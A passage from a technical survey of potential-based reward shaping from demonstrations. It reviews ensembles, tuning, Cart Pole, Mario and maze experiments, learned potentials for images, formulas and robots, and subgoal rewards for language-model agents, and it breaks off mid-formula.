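A program can avoid searching for the best scale by training agents with many scales on the same experience and letting them vote on each action. *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* (Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues, 2015) tested this in Mountain Car with three potentials, based on the car's position, height and speed, each at five scales. An unshaped learner brought the total to 16. Each learner ranked the actions in the current state, and the ensemble chose the action with the best combined rank. Voting by rank is necessary because learners with different potentials have Q-values of different sizes.

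For a single potential, even moderate changes of scale between 20 and 100 dramatically affected performance. The ensembles were much less sensitive. One ensemble used scales of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and another used 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Over 1,000 runs, neither performed significantly differently from an ensemble whose scales the researchers had tuned beforehand. In Cart Pole, an ensemble over five scales of one potential did much better than the average of its members.

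A designer could build such an ensemble from demonstrations, varying the width as well as the scale. Five widths and five scales would make 25 learners, one for each combination. If the potential is defined over state-action pairs, each learner should rank actions by Q′ + Φ before voting. Adding learners increases the computation but not the amount of experience needed.

In these experiments, the agent acted at random throughout training and used the vote only in evaluations, so shaping could speed up learning from the data but could not guide exploration. This limitation is important because guiding exploration is the main reason to use demonstrations when random behaviour almost never reaches the goal. Harutyunyan and colleagues also note that voting may work poorly if only a few members are good.

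Another option is to learn the strength of the guidance. Bahrpeyma describes a 2020 method by Hu and colleagues that adjusts the weight of the shaping reward according to its effect on the task return. In their tests, the method learned to ignore harmful shaping, but it requires a second optimisation process.

### A tuning order

1. Scale the state variables and choose the distance measure. Check on held-out demonstrations that the expert's action usually has the highest potential.
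2. Decide whether to initialise or shape.
3. Set the offset from the ordinary step reward and the initial Q-values. If it is large, make sure that the program bootstraps at time limits.
4. Set the scale to about 0.9 times the goal reward. If there is no goal reward, start with the typical difference in return between a good and a bad action.
5. Choose the distance at which a demonstrated action should keep half its potential, and compute σ. Then try half and twice that distance, which means a quarter and four times the variance.
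6. With the best width, try a scale three times smaller and, where the goal reward allows it, one three times larger.
7. Compare the result with an unshaped agent on at least ten new random seeds, and count the experience used for tuning. Repeat the comparison with a deliberately poor demonstration to see how long the agent takes to recover.

The agent's early behaviour usually shows which setting is wrong:

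| Problem | Signs |
|---|---|
| Too wide | Demonstrated actions have similar potentials almost everywhere, and the agent copies the expert in places where the action makes no sense |
| Too narrow | The agent follows the expert on the recorded path but acts at random after one slip |
| Too strong | The agent keeps repeating a demonstrated action long after the task reward has shown a better one |
| Too weak | The agent leaves the expert's path after a few tries, and its learning curve resembles that of an unshaped agent |

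A potential that is too narrow can produce the same learning curve as one that is too weak. To tell them apart, the designer can start the agent exactly in a demonstrated state, where the width doesn't affect the potential of the expert's action. The potential is too narrow if the agent follows the expert there, and too weak if it doesn't. A potential that is too wide causes mistakes mainly away from the demonstrated states, while one that is too strong also preserves the expert's own mistakes.

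## Testing the method in Cart Pole, Mario and a maze

Brys and colleagues tested similarity-based shaping in Cart Pole and Mario in 2015, and Suay and colleagues tested it in a maze and a more detailed version of Mario in 2016. Both studies used small learners that store values in tables or overlapping grids. Their results show how the method behaves, but they are too old to show how it would compare with current algorithms.

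### Cart Pole

The 2015 study compared four learners:

- Plain Q(λ), a form of Q-learning with eligibility traces. The parameter λ sets how strongly each update affects earlier steps.
- Q(λ) with similarity-based shaping.
- Q(λ) with HAT (Human-Agent Transfer), a 2011 method. It trains a classifier to imitate the recordings, then starts the Q-values of the classifier's recommended actions at 1 and all others at 0.
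- The classifier alone, a C4.5 decision tree that never learns from the task reward.

Brys and colleagues recorded ten demonstrations of each type and used each one in ten trials, for 100 trials per type. Trials that share a demonstration aren't independent. If the published 95% intervals were calculated as if they were, the intervals understate how much the results depend on which demonstration was used.

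The demonstrator in Cart Pole was a trained agent that followed a near-optimal policy but made random moves 5% of the time. Its recordings ranged from 1 to 4,096 steps, and the learners trained for 1,000 episodes. With 128 recorded steps, shaping learned much faster than plain Q(λ). HAT did worse because 128 steps were too few to train a useful classifier. The decision tree alone came close to optimal only with the longest recordings, while shaping did so with recordings orders of magnitude shorter.

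According to Brys and colleagues, two recorded steps can be enough. If one is a push to the left and the other a push to the right, the action recorded in the nearer state has the higher potential. A flat boundary halfway between the two recorded states therefore separates the states where left has the higher potential from those where right does. This simple rule can balance the pole if the two recorded states are in suitable places. A single recorded step is much less useful, since the same push then has the higher potential everywhere.

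With the longest recordings, both HAT and the decision tree did better than shaping. Brys and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrator's random moves. If the demonstrator picked these evenly from the two actions, half matched what it would have done anyway, so about 2.5% of the records were wrong, or about 3 in 128 steps and about 100 in 4,096. A decision tree groups many records into one region and outputs the most common action, so one wrong record among 40 has no effect. The potential uses only the nearest record of each action, so the wrong action gets the highest potential around every wrong record, however many correct ones are nearby. Longer recordings make these areas smaller but more numerous.

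Brys and colleagues point to a similar effect in 2002 work by Sammut and others, who trained a decision tree on recordings of human pilots. The tree removed the pilots' many small corrections and produced much smoother control.

HAT's guidance is also stronger, because it always separates the recommended action from the other one by a full point. With similarity-based shaping at σ = 0.2, two records at distances of 0.02 and 0.05 give potentials of 0.999 and 0.994, a difference of only 0.005. The comparison therefore can't show how much of HAT's advantage came from smoothing and how much from stronger guidance.

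### Mario with four demonstrators

In Mario, each demonstration was a single run through a level. Brys and colleagues used four kinds of demonstrator:

| Demonstrator | Average points | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal RL agent | 962 | Same state description as the learner, but a weak policy |
| Hand-written program | 1,250 | Chooses at random among three ways of going right |
| Human | 1,924 | Reacts slowly and pauses to assess the situation |
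| Near-optimal RL agent | 2,619 | Same state description as the learner |

The learners again trained for 1,000 episodes. Shaping matched or beat the other methods with every demonstrator, both in average score during training and in final score. Its main advantage was faster learning, since the final policies were about equally good. HAT with the suboptimal agent's recordings did slightly better than plain Q(λ) at the start and was then statistically indistinguishable from it.

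The decision tree did best when it imitated the hand-written program and worst when it imitated the human, who scored far more points than the program. Its performance depended more on the demonstrator's consistency than on skill. Brys and colleagues attribute shaping's advantage to its local use of each record, and the number of actions probably helped too. Suppose the human ran right, jumped right and stood still on three visits to the same state. All three actions get a potential of 1, and the agent can find the best of them by trial, whereas the tree has to choose one. The nine other actions start lower unless the human used them in very similar states. In Cart Pole, which has only two actions, contradictory records in the same state give the agent no guidance.

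The comparison covers only one version of HAT, which sets initial Q-values. Another version makes the agent follow the classifier's policy with a certain probability. Suay's doctoral thesis (2016) describes tests of both in Keepaway, a simulated football game in which three players try to keep the ball from two opponents. The version that follows the classifier's policy did at least as well as the alternatives, so the 2015 study may not have used the strongest form of its main competitor.

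### A strong start in the maze, then a setback

The next two studies compared similarity-based shaping with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. In 2015, Suay and colleagues derived a potential from each in Cart Pole, Mountain Car and Puddle World, where the agent has to avoid puddles. The inferred reward could work better than similarity when the demonstrations were bad.

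The 2016 study tested two ways of using the inferred reward. The static method uses the reward directly as the potential, and the dynamic method uses it to train a second value function, which supplies the potential. Suay and colleagues compared both with similarity-based shaping, HAT and an unshaped learner.

In the maze, the agent's state was its horizontal and vertical position, each between 0 and 1, and it moved 0.02 per step. Each step cost 1 point, hitting a wall cost 10, and reaching the goal earned 10. One of the researchers recorded ten deliberately imperfect demonstrations. All learners used Sarsa with eligibility traces, and the table gives averages over 25 trials of 150 episodes:

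| Method | First episode | Last episode | Total | Episodes needed to beat the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Sarsa | −3,730 | −223 | −151,526 | 110 |
| Similarity-based shaping | −324 | −186 | −159,635 | 136 |
| HAT | −165 | −222 | −150,141 | 135 |
| Static inferred reward | −7,973 | −166 | −93,592 | 90 |
| Dynamic inferred reward | −3,494 | −268 | −113,689 | 115 |

Similarity-based shaping scored about 3,400 more points than plain Sarsa in the first episode, but an average of 77 fewer per episode over the remaining 149. Its total was about 5% worse. The difference in totals (p = 0.022) is weak evidence because Suay and colleagues made ten pairwise comparisons between methods for total reward alone. None of the differences in the last episode were significant.

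HAT also started well, got worse and then recovered. Suay and colleagues attribute the drop to the penalty for each step, which soon makes the actions the agent has tried look worse than those it hasn't. The agent leaves the good route and returns only after finding out that the alternatives are worse.

The strength of the guidance probably prolonged this phase. Suay and colleagues multiplied the shaping signals by 100, although reaching the goal was worth only 10. If they scaled the initial Q-values the same way, actions near the demonstrations started with values of up to 100, while their true values were mostly negative. When the next state's values are just as inflated, an update at their learning rate lowers an estimate by only about 0.25. The agent would then need hundreds of updates to correct one estimate, and it may have had to correct several in each state. The paper doesn't report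 σ for similarity-based shaping, so the size of the affected area is unknown.

Suay and colleagues also report that every learner eventually beat the human demonstrator, who averaged −327.5. This may be because the demonstrator took smaller steps than the agents. According to Suay, the shortest route was 2.665 long, and the demonstrator's routes were on average 27.4% longer, or about 3.4. The demonstrator took 337.5 steps on average, which implies about 0.01 per step, half the agents' 0.02. At the agents' step size, the same routes would take about 170 steps and score about −160, which is better than any learner's final average. The HAT agent, which began by copying the demonstrator, scored −165 in its first episode, which supports this explanation.

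### Mario again, with 27 variables

In the more detailed Mario, the learners used Q(λ) for 20,000 episodes, each on a randomly generated level. A human who averaged 1,224 points provided ten demonstrations. These are averages over ten trials:

| Method | First episode | Final score | Total (millions) | Episodes needed to beat the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q(λ) | −425 | 1,410 | 20.1 | 11,000 |
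| Similarity-based shaping | 130 | 1,268 | 22.3 | 12,000 |
| HAT | −457 | 867 | 13.3 | never |
| Static inferred reward | −44 | 1,432 | 22.3 | 10,000 |
| Dynamic inferred reward | −391 | 1,399 | 25.7 | 4,000 |

Similarity-based shaping earned 11% more in total than plain Q(λ) (p = 0.00014), although it needed 1,000 more episodes to beat the human. It gained its lead early in training but had a lower average score at the end.

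Suay and colleagues write that plain Q(λ) and the two methods with inferred rewards finished significantly better than similarity-based shaping and HAT, but their tests support only two of those six comparisons. Similarity-based shaping finished significantly below the static method (p = 0.040) and the dynamic method (p < 0.001). It also finished 143 points below plain Q(λ), but the p-value of 0.059 was just above the usual threshold of 0.05. None of the three comparisons with HAT was close to significant.

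The final averages and p-values are also hard to reconcile. Similarity-based shaping finished 401 points ahead of HAT (p = 0.023), yet plain Q(λ)'s larger lead of 543 points over HAT had p = 0.717. Both results are possible only if plain Q(λ) varied so much between trials that its standard error was nearly 1,500 points. But then its 143-point lead over similarity-based shaping would have a p-value of about 0.9, not the reported 0.059. The averages and the tests may cover different sets of final episodes. The published figures do not support a firm ranking of the final scores.

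The paper also overstates the results for total reward. Its introduction claims that both new methods earned significantly more than all the other techniques in both tasks (p-values below 0.0001). But in Mario, the static method and similarity-based shaping had almost identical totals, 22.34 and 22.33 million (p = 0.98).

If similarity-based shaping really did finish lower, a leftover preference for the human's actions probably wasn't the cause. The shaping potential peaked at 1, while a coin was worth 16 points, finishing the level 1,024 and dying −512. At a learning rate of 0.01, one death lowers the estimate for the last action by about 5 points, enough to cancel even the largest potential. The potential mattered early on, when the agent had received few rewards, because the greedy choice depends only on which action ranks first, so even a small difference can change it.

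An error in the action rule could have had a lasting effect. If the program added shaping rewards but selected actions by the learned Q-values alone, it could choose an action up to 1 point worse at each decision. The shortest human demonstration had 953 steps, so the losses could add up to a gap of this size over a run of similar length. The paper doesn't specify which rule the agent used. Partial observation and chance are other possible explanations.

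Suay and colleagues also shortened the demonstrations for the dynamic method from 953 steps to 500 or 100. Total reward fell significantly, but the final scores didn't differ significantly.

### Why the two Mario studies are hard to compare

The lower final score in 2016 doesn't necessarily contradict the good results of 2015, because almost everything changed between the two studies:

| Setting | 2015 | 2016 |
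|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 27 |
| Storage of values | One table | 32 overlapping grids |
| Demonstrations | One run | Ten runs of at least 953 steps |
| Human demonstrator's average | 1,924 | 1,224 |
| Training episodes | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| σ | 0.5 | Not reported |

The longer training alone could explain the different conclusions. In the 2016 results, shaping did better early in training even with the more detailed state, and the 2015 study ran for only a twentieth as many episodes.

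The larger state also affects the methods differently. If σ stayed at 0.5, the extra yes-or-no variables would have lowered similarities so much that the potential distinguished poorly between actions in most situations. For HAT, Suay suggests that learning rules from demonstrations, which worked with Keepaway's 13 variables, may not have been effective with 27. Neither study varied the state description while keeping the demonstrations the same, so the size of this effect is unknown.

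Hand-tuning may also have favoured similarity-based shaping in the 2015 study, because that method had more settings to choose than the plain learner. Brys and colleagues chose separately for each task whether to use initialisation, shaping or both.

### Later tests by Li

In *Reinforcement learning from internal, partially correct, and multiple demonstrations*, Li (2019) repeated the Cart Pole test with the 2015 settings and ten imperfect human demonstrations. Similarity-based shaping again gave the agent a head start over plain Q(λ). An agent that gradually replaced the human's demonstrations with its own best experiences soon overtook both. Brys co-authored the papers behind this part of the thesis, so this test isn't an independent replication.

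Li also tried higher values of λ, because the 0.25 used in 2015 seemed low. At 0.4 and 0.8, plain Q(λ) learned significantly faster. The agent that reused its own experiences kept its lead at these settings, but Li doesn't report the same check for the 2015 method. Part of shaping's original advantage may therefore have come from comparing it with a poorly tuned Q(λ).

Similarity-based shaping did badly in two other tasks. One was a small maze with walls and only four demonstrated steps, all correct. Shaping didn't help, and Li suggests it may have slowed learning. A simpler example in the thesis, a 3 × 3 grid, shows why. If the only demonstration is one step up, "up" has the highest potential in every state, including states where it leads into a trap. Narrowing the Gaussian doesn't change this ranking.

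Li solves this by ignoring demonstrations beyond a fixed radius. In the small maze, an agent that used this cut-off learned faster and more steadily. However, the agent also used a weighted vote instead of the nearest record and followed its advice with a set probability, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the radius. A designer can add the same cut-off to a similarity potential by setting the potential to 0 beyond the chosen distance.

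The other task was Flappy Bird, a video game in which a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes. The agent learned from images using DQN, and Li measured similarity by counting the pixels that differed. With this potential, the agent did worse than plain DQN. A small change in the bird's height can change many pixels even if the right action stays the same.

### Designing a fair test

A convincing test of the method would include bad demonstrations. The demonstrators in these studies were often imperfect, but their recordings still contained useful advice. Suay's tests of HAT in Keepaway suggest a better design, because they made the same teacher worse in controlled ways. In one condition the game ran about five times faster, and in another the teacher could use only two actions. These handicaps reduced the average length of the teacher's episodes from 10.5 seconds to 4.3 and 5.2 seconds.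 The agent still reached about the same final performance, but learned more slowly than without them. For similarity-based shaping in Cart Pole, a researcher could go further by swapping "left" and "right" in a growing share of the records and measuring how many more episodes the agent needs to recover.

The plain learner should get as much tuning as the shaped one, including of its λ, learning rate, exploration rate and initial Q-values. A researcher could give each method the same number of trial runs for choosing settings, then compare the methods on new random seeds and new demonstrations. The comparison should include the version of HAT that follows the classifier's policy and the later method in *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Confidence-Based Demonstrations*, which accounts for the learner's uncertainty about the demonstrator's policy.

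The program should use the biased greedy rule whenever it adds a shaping reward based on state-action pairs, and the published description should include this rule. A small task with a Q-table provides a simple check for agents that both initialise and shape. Given the same random numbers, such an agent should make exactly the same decisions as one that starts its table at twice the potential and receives no shaping reward, so any difference points to a programming error.

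Training should continue until performance stops improving, and the final evaluation should use only the task reward, without random exploration. The 2016 maze study stopped training too early. With steps of 0.02, the shortest route takes at least 133 steps and earns at most about −123, while the best final average was −166. Exploration accounts for some of this gap, but the agents probably could have improved further.

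The number of different demonstrations matters as much as the number of trials. Running 100 trials, each with its own recording, would measure how much results vary between recordings far better than running ten trials on each of ten recordings. To find out whether the state description caused the change in Mario, a researcher would record each run once, convert it into both the 6-variable and the 27-variable form, and train every method on both.

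## Learning the potential when states are complex

Similarity-based shaping works best when a state is a short list of well-chosen numbers, because a small distance between states then usually means that the situations are similar. Distance is often unreliable when states are images, dozens of variables or long sequences of symbols. Several groups have therefore replaced the distance to the nearest demonstrated state with a potential learned from the demonstrations.

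### Why distance becomes uninformative

If states have two independent variables spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of the squared distance between random states is 84% of its mean. With 10,000 such variables, as many as the pixels in a 100 × 100 grey image, it is only 1.2%. Almost every demonstration is then about equally far away, and details that don't matter for the task can decide which one counts as nearest. Real images are more regular than random pixels, but Li's Flappy Bird agent, which compared images pixel by pixel, still did worse than an agent without demonstrations.

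Sequences of symbols are also hard to compare. In *Learning from Expert Factors*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues train an agent to write formulas that predict investment returns, one symbol at a time. To measure the distance between two formulas, a program has to assign the symbols arbitrary numbers. In their list, the opening price is 22 and the closing price is 23, while the constant 30 is 46 and the marker that ends a formula is 47. Both pairs are 1 apart, but replacing the constant with the end marker would cut the formula short. Inserting one symbol also shifts all the later ones, which can make two nearly identical formulas look very different.

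A potential that leaves out the action has another problem, which no distance measure can fix. It equals 1 at every recorded state, so it draws the agent onto the expert's path but doesn't indicate which way to go along it. If the recordings lack actions, the direction has to come from another source, usually an estimate of progress.

### A weighted sum of features

The static method of Suay and colleagues replaces the stored demonstrations with a short list of weights. The designer chooses features f₁ to fₙ, which the program computes from the state, and the potential is

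Φ(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + wₙfₙ(s)

Relative-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (Boularias et al., 2011) finds the weights without a model of the environment. In its usual form, it considers the probability distributions over trajectories that match the average features of the demonstrations, and picks the one closest to a reference distribution, such as that of an agent acting at random. Features more common in the demonstrations than in the reference trajectories tend to get positive weights.

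Suay and colleagues write that they used the demonstrated trajectories as the reference. If they had done exactly that, every weight would be zero, because the demonstrations already match their own features, so the program presumably used a different reference.

The algorithm needs trajectories of equal length. In the maze, where demonstrations took between 328 and 353 steps, Suay and colleagues padded the shorter ones by repeating their last observation, which gives the goal some extra weight. In Mario, they cut the longer demonstrations off at 953 steps.

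Because the weights apply in every state, the potential also assigns values to states the expert never visited. How well it works there depends on the features. If the features in the maze were just the two coordinates, the potential would rise in the same direction everywhere and could not guide the agent around a wall. With a separate feature for each small cell of the maze, the potential could rise along the expert's route, but it would give no guidance in unvisited cells.

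The method also averages over contradictory demonstrations, whereas the nearest-record rule would give both actions full support. The potential is fixed and depends only on the state, so the shaping is potential-based in the original 1999 sense and the agent can use the plain greedy rule.

An inferred reward is still an odd choice for a potential. The ideal potential of a state is the best return available from that state onward, whereas an inferred reward describes only how desirable the state itself is. If an expert passes through each cell of a corridor once, the algorithm has no basis for scoring the last cell above the first. This may partly explain why the method had the worst first episode in the maze, although it went on to earn the highest total.

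### Generative models of demonstrated pairs

In *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models*, Wu, Mozifian and Shkurti keep the action as an input to the potential and learn which state-action pairs are typical of the expert. They test two kinds of generative model.

A normalizing flow estimates a probability density. It starts with a simple bell-shaped distribution and passes it through a series of invertible functions, which stretch and bend it until it fits the demonstrated pairs. For one such function f, which turns z₀ into z₁, the density is

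p₁(z₁) = p₀(z₀) / |det J(z₀)|

Here J is the matrix of f's derivatives, and its determinant measures how much f expands the space around z₀. Each function shifts and scales every variable by amounts that depend only on the variables before it. This makes J triangular, so the determinant is just the product of its diagonal entries. Training maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations, with a penalty on steep changes in the density. The potential is

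Φ(s, a) = c log(p(s, a) + ε)

where c sets the scale and the small constant ε keeps the logarithm finite.

The logarithm helps extend the guidance to states further from the demonstrations. Suppose the density were a single Gaussian with a variance of 0.01. Moving from 0.5 to 0.4 away from its centre would raise the 2015 similarity by only 0.0003, but would raise the logarithm by 4.5. The potential therefore keeps sloping towards the demonstrations far beyond the point where a Gaussian similarity becomes flat, until the density is so small that ε dominates. However, the data barely constrain the model at such distances, so the slope may point the wrong way.

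The logarithm also makes the potential strongly negative far from the demonstrations. In a task that can end early, failing would bring a large immediate reward, as falling into lava did in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's tests. Wu, Mozifian and Shkurti avoided this problem because their episodes ran for a fixed number of steps.

The other model is a generative adversarial network. A generator produces fake state-action pairs, and a discriminator D learns to score real pairs above fake ones. The potential is Φ(s, a) = cD(s, a). A penalty in training keeps the slope of D close to 1, so that the score changes gradually between demonstrations. Flows train very slowly on images, though they worked without trouble on about 30 variables. Adversarial networks can in principle be used with images, but these experiments used only numerical states.

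### Treating imperfect demonstrations as advice

Many methods add a penalty for deviating from the expert, so that the agent maximises

(expected return) − β Σ (π(sᵢ) − aᵢ)²

over the demonstrated pairs (sᵢ, aᵢ). If the expert's actions were poor, this changes which policy is best. It also forces a compromise between conflicting demonstrations. If one demonstrator steered left around an obstacle and another steered right, the penalty is smallest for driving straight at it. A generative model can give high scores to both actions and a low one to the average.

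The paper's claim that demonstrations do not bias the result depends on the agent following the biased greedy rule exactly and estimating Q′ accurately. An agent that uses neural networks can do both only approximately.

In simulation, a robot arm had to insert a peg into a hole or carry an object to a target, with a reward of −1 per step until it succeeded. Over five random seeds, the agent with the flow potential learned both tasks, and the one with the adversarial potential converged in four of the five. TD3, the underlying algorithm, never found the goal on its own. Pure imitation worked only from some starting positions.

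One experiment used a simplified peg task to test the effect of bad demonstrations. Some demonstrations lifted the peg much too high, and others pushed it away from the best path in places where the agent had to pass. Agents trained with either potential still learned the optimal policy. An agent trained with an imitation penalty succeeded when the task reward had a relative weight of 0.01, but not when the weight was 0.0001. GAIL, an imitation method, failed even with good demonstrations.

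On a real arm, the agent with the adversarial potential learned a good policy in about 200 episodes. Its performance then dropped because it tried to straighten its path to save time and began hitting the holder. In this test, the task reward also gave partial credit for holding the peg above the hole, so it was less sparse than in simulation.

### Running from video

Videos show positions but not the muscle signals that produced them. Malysheva, Kudenko and Shpilman (2020), in *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data*, trained a simulated two-legged runner with potentials from three videos, one each of a person, a cartoon character and a computer-game character. They marked the knees and feet by hand at four moments in each half step, and measured every position relative to the pelvis. In the version that worked best, the potential was the sum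 of 1/distance over the runner's body parts, where distance is measured from each body part to the corresponding position in the video.

The program doesn't learn this potential. The improvement comes from choosing a few relevant coordinates from the state's 112 features. Because the positions are relative to the pelvis, the guidance applies anywhere on the course, including stretches that don't appear in any video.

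The runner trained with the video of the person was twice as fast as a strong unshaped agent after 12 hours and still clearly ahead after 24. Malysheva and colleagues then took their demonstrations from a weak simulated runner. After 12 hours, the new agent was about level with an unshaped agent, so the poor demonstrations neither helped nor hurt much. After 20 hours, it performed more than twice as well as its demonstrator.

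A potential built from inverse distances has no upper limit. A foot that is 0.1 from its recorded position adds 10 to the potential, and one that is 0.001 away adds 1,000. Because the shaping reward is a difference in potential, it can jump by similar amounts, which can disrupt a neural network's training. The invariance proof for tasks that never end also requires a bounded potential. Capping the potential would solve both problems.

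### Demonstration states as moving goals

Wang, Warnell and Stone (2023), in *D-Shape*, use a single recording without actions and give it a direction by making its states into goals. At time t, the agent sees its own state s and a goal g, which is the expert's next state. The potential is the negative distance between them:

Φ(s, g) = −d(s, g)

The goal moves along the recording at every step. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent is three squares from its goal. The agent gets a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−3) + 3 = +0.3 if it keeps pace with the goal, and 0.9 × (−4) + 3 = −0.6 if it falls one square further behind.

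To learn how to reach states the expert never visited, the agent also replays its own experience with different goals. The program takes pairs of consecutive states that the agent reached, treats them as the goals, and recomputes the shaping reward, but leaves the task reward unchanged.

The agent observes the goal as part of the state, so the shaping is an ordinary potential difference over states. The task reward doesn't depend on the goal, so the best actions in a state are the same for every goal. Wang, Warnell and Stone prove that a policy that is optimal in the extended task is therefore optimal in the original one, whichever training goal it receives.

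The experiments used empty square grids with sides of 10, 20 and 30, where the agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite one. With an optimal demonstration, D-Shape learned faster than plain Q-learning, a version of similarity-based shaping without actions, and an agent that received the negative distance directly as a reward. Each result averages 30 runs. D-Shape also converged to the optimal return when the demonstration ended at the wrong square, up to 12 squares from the goal in the largest grid. The agent with the direct distance reward did too when the reward's weight was well chosen, but at the largest weight tested its return moved away from the optimum.

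Removing the replayed goals made D-Shape learn more slowly, but removing the shaping made it no better than Q-learning, so most of the gain came from the potential. However, these grids suit the method unusually well because they have no walls, which makes the distance to a nearby goal an almost perfect guide. Similarity-based shaping, by contrast, did not have the recorded actions it normally uses for direction.

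### Matching fragments of expert formulas

For formulas, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues avoid distance altogether. Their potential is the share of expert fragments that exactly match what the agent has written so far:

Φ = (matching fragments of length t) / (all expert fragments of length t)

Suppose the agent has written two symbols, and 10 of the experts' 100 two-symbol fragments match, so the potential is 0.10. If the agent adds a symbol that experts also used there, perhaps 6 of 90 longer fragments match, and the potential drops to 0.067. If it adds a symbol that no expert used there, the potential drops to 0. With γ = 1, the shaping rewards are −0.033 and −0.10, so the guidance works mostly by penalising departures from familiar patterns. Once nothing matches, the potential stays at zero, and the method gives no guidance beyond the fragments in its collection. It also fails to match formulas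 that are equivalent to an expert's but written differently, such as a squared bracket and its expansion.

Even without shaping, the discount factor would have to be 1. The task reward arrives only when the formula is complete, so discounting would favour short formulas even if longer ones predicted better.

The shaping has the form of a potential difference, but the paper's proof drops the potential of the finished formula, which undermines the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If the expert collection has only two fragments as long as the finished formula and the agent copies one, this potential leaves a bonus of 0.5, while the correlations used as the task reward were only about 0.06 in later tests.

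The other detail is reward centring, which subtracts a running average from the reward at every step. In a task that never ends, this affects all policies equally. But formulas vary in length, and the average is subtracted more times from longer ones. With an average reward of 0.005 per symbol, ten extra symbols would lower the total reward by 0.05, almost the whole reward for a typical good formula.

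On data from six stock indexes, the method improved the rank correlation in training by 9.29% over other potential-based shaping. This margin may be misleading because the competing potential, as printed, is the distance from the expert's formulas rather than its negative. That potential would reward the agent for moving away from the formulas, so unless this is a misprint, the comparison was unfair. On later data from two of the indexes, the method's rank correlations were 0.057 and 0.072, against 0.059 and 0.071 for QFR, the strongest competitor overall.

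### Potentials from image comparisons

The image-comparison method that Müller and Kudenko published in 2026 needs no demonstrations. The designer describes the goal in a sentence, such as opening a drawer, and a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, compares pairs of images from the agent's own attempts. From its choices, a neural network learns a score r for each image such that

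P(image 1 is closer to the goal) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

The program rescales the score and uses it as the potential. Unlike a fixed set of demonstrations, this guidance extends to states no one anticipated, because the model labels new images as the agent explores.

Müller and Kudenko used small models with 8 and 16 billion parameters, whose answers were often wrong. Always choosing the same position in the pair would have been right 49.5% of the time. The table compares the learned potential with the same kind of score added directly to the reward, over five runs per task:

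| Task | Correct comparisons | Score as potential | Score as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open window | 55% | Faster than no shaping | Similar gain |
| Press button | 59% | Faster than no shaping | Interfered with learning |
| Flip light switch | 60% | Faster than no shaping | Interfered with learning |
| Turn on burner | 70% | Faster than no shaping | Interfered with learning |
| Open microwave | 75% | Faster than no shaping | Similar gain |

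The direct reward failed when 70% of the comparisons were correct and worked when 55% were, so accuracy alone doesn't predict when the direct reward is safe to use. In two other tasks, opening a drawer and opening a door, the comparisons were no better than chance. The potential helped only slightly in these tasks, but the agent did no worse than one without shaping.

To isolate the effect of wrong answers, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that answered a fixed share of comparisons correctly. The agent learned to open the door even when every comparison was wrong, though it started more slowly. Clear gains began when 60% of the answers were correct. These agents received the positions of the robot and objects as numbers, and only the potential depended on images, so the tests don't show how the method works for an agent that learns from images.

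### Learned progress on robots

Several recent robot systems learn to estimate how far a task has advanced and use this estimate as the potential. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) explains why they need the full formula γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), rather than just the increase in progress. If the agent maximised the discounted sum of plain increases, the total would be

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

This amounts to a small payment at every step for the current level of progress, even if the robot does nothing.

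Suppose a robot has reached progress 0.9 and has one attempt at the last move, after which the episode ends. Success brings a task reward of 1 and raises progress to 1, while failure lowers progress to 0. If the shaping reward is just the increase in progress, success gives a total of 1.1, failure gives −0.9 and waiting gives 0, so the robot should wait forever unless its chance of success is above 45%. With the full formula and a terminal potential of zero, success gives 0.1, while failing and waiting forever both give −0.9, so the robot should try the move if it has any chance of success.

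*Event2Reward* (2026) uses the full formula with a terminal potential of zero. Its progress estimate must also fall when the robot undoes something it had achieved, or the robot would keep credit for lost progress. *AtomicRL* (2026) instead gives no shaping reward on the last step, the approach that Grześ found insufficient. But it also reduces the shaping weight as training proceeds, which shrinks any resulting bias.

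In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) learn a progress estimate from only five demonstrations per task. Their program tracks points on the gripper and the objects in three dimensions, so colours and camera angles matter less. A language model then writes candidate potential functions as short code, for example with separate stages for reaching, grasping and turning. An optimiser tunes the numbers in the code. A good candidate's value rises steadily during the demonstrations, and it identifies the stages in the right order.

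After 20 minutes of training with this potential, a real robot arm opened a box and inserted a peg in all 20 attempts at each task. With the strongest competing reward model, it opened the box 8 times and inserted the peg 5 times, and with only a success signal, it never did either. Unscrewing a light bulb was harder. The arm succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts after an hour of training with the potential, and in none with the other methods. The same potential also worked for training on boxes that weren't in the demonstrations, with 18 and 17 successes out of 20.

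When a neural network replaced the code, the progress estimates rose even more steadily during successful runs but were worse at ranking successful, partly successful and random runs. This is probably because progress only ever rises in good demonstrations, so a network can fit them by relying on signs of elapsed time. Failed runs show some of the same signs.

Xu and colleagues also add a milestone potential, which tracks the highest level of progress so far. Under ordinary shaping, a robot that lifts an object and drops it at the end gets almost the same total reward as one that never touched it. They object to this, but policy invariance requires it. Milestones can change when the robot receives guidance, but they cannot add a lasting reward for partial success without losing that invariance.

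### Direct similarity rewards for language models

Training for language models often drops the potential difference. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) reward a web-browsing agent for reaching intermediate milestones. They call this a "pragmatic" approach that gives up strict policy invariance to make learning easier. Their training raised the success rate of a 12-billion-parameter model from 6.4% to 43.0%. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that even a bonus the agent can collect only once may change which behaviour it prefers.

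Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to the idea of similarity to an expert's actions. They split expert solutions to hard maths problems into steps. The model sees the problem and the expert's earlier steps, reasons freely, and then writes the next step. Its reward is

2M / T

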